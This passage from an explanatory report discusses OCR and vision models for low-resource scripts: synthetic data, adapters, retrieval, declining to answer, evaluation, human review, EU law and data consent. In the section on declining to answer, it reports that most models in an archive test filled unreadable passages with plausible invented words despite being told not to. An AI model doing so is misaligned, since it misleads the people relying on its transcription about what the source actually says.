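The average character error rate (CER) fell from 94.5% to 22.7%, but Tesseract, a much older open-source program, had a CER of 20.6% on the same pages. The new model had a lower error rate than Tesseract in five languages, including Tamil and Punjabi. It did worse in the other five, including Hindi, where its rate was 16.0% and Tesseract's was 9.0%. In Bengali, the language of most of West Bengal's old voter rolls, the new model's rate was 23.5%. If errors at that rate were independent from character to character,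 over 99% of 20-character names would contain at least one.

The new model did better on whole words, getting 46.3% wrong on average, compared with 58.3% for Tesseract. The Telugu figure behind this average, only 6.5% of words wrong, looks like a misprint because 28.2% of characters were wrong. If the true figure was 65%, the average would be about 52%, still better than Tesseract's.

All the test pages were synthetic too, and came from the same kinds of document as the training pages, so results on real Indian documents could be quite different. *Nayana* (Kolavi, 2025) later extended the method to 2.2 million images in 22 languages.

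Most of the 148 bottom-tier scripts that Kargaran and colleagues tested have only one free font family in Google's collection. A developer can blur and rotate that font in many ways, but every letter will keep the same basic shape, and old books or shop signs may use different ones.

Many of these scripts also have very little digital text. Kargaran and colleagues mention random strings of letters as a possible source of training data. These strings could teach a model the letters' shapes but not which letters usually go together, and knowing that helps it read worn or unclear print.

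Real pages can fill some of this gap without much transcription. *No Labels No Problem* describes a system for printed Indian scripts that reads unlabelled words, keeps its high-confidence readings, and trains on them as if they were correct. The researchers report better results on damaged historical documents. The risk is that the system also trains on its confident mistakes. The method also needs a system that can already read the script to some extent, so it can't help with scripts that no system can read.

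*What Can Low Resource Languages Learn From Each Other?* (2026) combines real images with 240,000 synthetic ones per language and trains one model on ten Indian scripts. Joint training should help most where scripts share features.

### Adapters for particular scripts

Retraining a whole model for one script is expensive and can damage what it already does well. An adapter is a small set of extra numbers that adjusts a trained model while leaving the original numbers alone. The most common kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, to a large table W:

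new W = W + (α / r) × B × A

Here r is the width of the thin tables and α sets the strength of the adjustment. A 1,000 by 1,000 table has a million numbers. With r = 64, the two thin tables together have 128,000, about an eighth as many to train and store.

Kolavi and colleagues compared adapters with full retraining, scoring the output from 0 to 1 by how closely its word sequences matched the correct text.

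| Method | Hindi | English after Hindi training | Tamil | English after Tamil training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, r = 32 | 0.29 | 0.84 | not given | not given |
| Adapter, r = 64 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Full retraining | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The larger adapter did better than full retraining in both Indian languages and kept more of the model's English performance. It kept less than the smaller adapter did, so learning a new script still made the model somewhat worse at English.

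A single adapter for several languages can be better than one for each. When Kolavi and colleagues trained on Hindi, the model also improved on Marathi, which uses the same script. Separate adapters lost this benefit. They also require the system to pick the right one for each page, which is a problem if it can't recognise the script.

The researchers also added Hindi tokens to the model's list, but accuracy stayed at 50–60%. They concluded that the main difficulty was recognising the shapes. However, new tokens start out untrained, so more data might have changed the result.

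Researchers have applied adapters to a few scripts with very little digital text. Kargaran and colleagues describe OmniOCR, which covers Tibetan, Shui, Ancient Yi and Dongba, all used by minorities in China. Its data consist of single characters, so the results are weak evidence that the method can read a line of text, let alone a page. *IndicPage OCR* deals with full pages of Indian handwriting. It mainly adapts the part of the model that writes the text, and trains on words, then lines, then whole pages. This closed over 90% of the gap in character errors between free and commercial systems.

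### Looking up references

A system can also look things up while it answers. It compares a photo with a collection of labelled pictures or articles, retrieves the closest matches and gives them to the model along with the question. A museum or community group could add, correct or remove an entry for a ritual object without retraining the model.

*M4-RAG*, the test discussed earlier, found that retrieval helped smaller models but often made larger ones worse. Retrieval also depends on finding the right reference. If the image encoder places a photo of a Khmer dancer closest to pictures of animals, the system will retrieve information about animals.

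Looking up facts about a script is less promising, since hints about the script and its characters barely helped GPT-4.1. For names on official records, a reference list could lead a system to wrongly replace an unusual surname with a common one on the list.

### Declining to answer

If a system can't read a page, the next best thing is for it to return nothing. Developers can train a model to do this by including images it shouldn't try to read, labeled "unreadable". They can also suppress any answer below a set confidence threshold. Instructing a model to return nothing is less reliable, since most models in the Uruguayan archive test filled unreadable passages with plausible words despite instructions not to.

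The right threshold depends on how harmful a false answer is compared with how useful a correct one would be. If p is the chance that an answer is correct, giving it is worthwhile when:

p > harm of a false answer / (harm of a false answer + benefit of a correct one)

Misreading a restaurant menu might do about as much harm as reading it correctly does good, so an answer with a 51% chance of being right is worth giving. If misreading a medicine label does nine times as much harm as reading it correctly does good, the system should give no answer when its chance of being right is below 90%.

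A confidence threshold only works if the confidence figures are accurate, which some blind users doubted. A threshold set on English text could let through fluent nonsense in Khmer, so developers need to set a separate one for each script, using pages whose correct text they already know.

Little is lost when a model returns no text instead of nonsense. dots.ocr, which returned no text more often than any other model in Kargaran and colleagues' test, can be compared with its successor, dots.mocr.

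| Output, averaged over 158 scripts | dots.ocr | dots.mocr |
|---|---|---|
| Right script | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| Wrong script | 38.3% | 50.2% |
| Meaningless characters | 3.8% | 17.4% |
| Nothing | 42.1% | 16.3% |

The successor returned blank output much less often, but almost all of the extra text was in the wrong script or meaningless. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the models may differ in other ways. On a smudged English page, a more cautious model would probably leave out some text that it could have read correctly.

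Rerunning a model can fix some failures. *Mobilizing the Archive* (2026) describes a test of dots.ocr on rendered sentences in over 200 languages, in which the model sometimes repeated text endlessly. Whenever the output exceeded a length limit, the researchers ran the model again with more randomness. This lowered the average error rate from 7.88% to 5.66%. The method requires only some extra computing, but the length check doesn't catch false text of normal length.

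If an app declines to answer mainly when text is in a non-Latin script, people who read those scripts no longer get false information, but they still have to find someone to help.

### Testing, review and appeal

Buyers can't choose a suitable system from a single average score. Li and colleagues publish results for each of their 17 languages and keep 680 of their 3,400 images private so that developers can't train on the answers. *MORE* also gives scores by language, but some are hard to believe. In one table, Qwen2.5-VL scores 100 for Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives, and MinerU 2.5 scores zero. A perfect score probably means there were very few test items, so published results should include the number of items.

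The best system can differ even between two languages of the same country. *Zero-shot OCR Accuracy of Low-Resourced Languages* (Jayatilleke and de Silva, 2025) compared programs on Sinhala and Tamil, both official languages of Sri Lanka. Surya was best for Sinhala, with a word error rate of 2.61%, while Google's Document AI was best for Tamil, with a character error rate of 0.78%. An office that handles both languages might need both programs.

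Published tests cannot replace a test on the records an office plans to process, but that test can be small. For the West Bengal rolls, checking 100 randomly chosen names against the scanned pages would have been enough to tell 95% accuracy from 60%, because the margins of error would be about 4 and 10 points, respectively. With 1,000 names, the margins would be about 1 and 3 points. Officials would need a separate sample for each script and type of document, and probably for each district with unusually bad scans.

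Human review costs more, and it fails if reviewers are rushed. An officer with seven seconds per notice can't compare two spellings with a page from 2002. Reviewers need to see the original image next to the software's reading, be able to read the script, and have permission to dismiss a flag. Offices can limit the work by sending reviewers only the names that matter and that the software read with low confidence, but this misses errors made with high confidence.

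People also need a way to contest the result. In West Bengal, most of the burden fell on voters, who had to attend hearings and find documents. It would be fairer for the agency to check its own reading first, then send the person the image and the transcription if a discrepancy remains. Many people could then spot a wrong reading at a glance. Blind people and those who can't read would need another way to check it.

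### Legal duties in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, makes part of this a legal duty for developers of high-risk systems. Under Article 10, the data they use to train and test a system must take into account, as far as the system's purpose requires, the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. Developers must also check the data for gaps and for biases likely to affect safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

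High-risk systems include many of those used in decisions about asylum, welfare benefits and jobs. An app that describes photos or software that tags museum objects would normally fall outside Article 10.

OCR may be exempt even in a government office, because the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. Its introduction gives three examples: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories, and finding duplicates among many applications. Reading an old voter roll into a table is much like the first, but it is at least debatable whether the exemption should apply when a misread name can lead to a hearing.

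Article 10 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying it until December 2, 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Anyone relying on it will need to check which date applies to their system.

### Who benefits from wider data collection

Several of these remedies require more photos and texts from communities that have supplied few so far. One objection is that collecting them repeats an old pattern in which outsiders take something of value and give little back. A company could use pictures of a people's ceremonies to improve a product that few of them can afford, and leave them no say in how others use it.

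This objection applies most strongly to web collection. Wang and colleagues took their 100 billion pairs from public web pages, and company policy prevents them from releasing the data. A community therefore has no practical way to find out which of its pictures are in the dataset or to withdraw them.

GeoDE's contributors were paid and gave explicit permission for their photos to be used in machine learning. They were instructed to avoid photographing people, and only 0.78% of the images contained identifiable information. But the researchers own the copyright. GeoDE also includes religious buildings, and one person's consent to sell a photo of a shrine doesn't necessarily reflect the wishes of everyone who worships there.

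Supporters of wider collection can reply that leaving communities out also harms them. A blind Khmer speaker who hears nonsense from an app gains nothing from the absence of Khmer in its training data. This argument is strong when the new data improve a service that the community uses. It is weaker for web-scale datasets, which have so far improved recognition of landmarks much more than recognition of objects in poor homes, and so may benefit tourists before local people.

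Communities can also control the data themselves. Under the CARE Principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, Indigenous peoples should benefit from data about them and have authority over its use. A community might allow a museum to use its photos for a catalogue but not for a commercial model, or withhold sacred images altogether. The drawback is that developers have to negotiate with many groups, and some material will never be available. Members of a community may also disagree about who should decide.

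Local control is most realistic where the system is small. The Kashmiri recogniser has about 9.7 million parameters, and Iqbal and colleagues trained it partly on an RTX 3050, a consumer graphics card. They have released the trained models, the code for running them and 285,864 images of text lines. The models' licence is permissive, but users have to accept conditions before downloading them. The rights to the underlying text and fonts still matter, and the researchers plan to document them when they release the software that generates the images.

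Better recognition can also be used against the people it is meant to help. Software that reads Bengali names accurately would spare many voters a hearing, but would also make it easier to sort voters by religion, as Alt News did to look for bias. Consent to the collection of training data doesn't settle who may use the finished system, or for what purpose.
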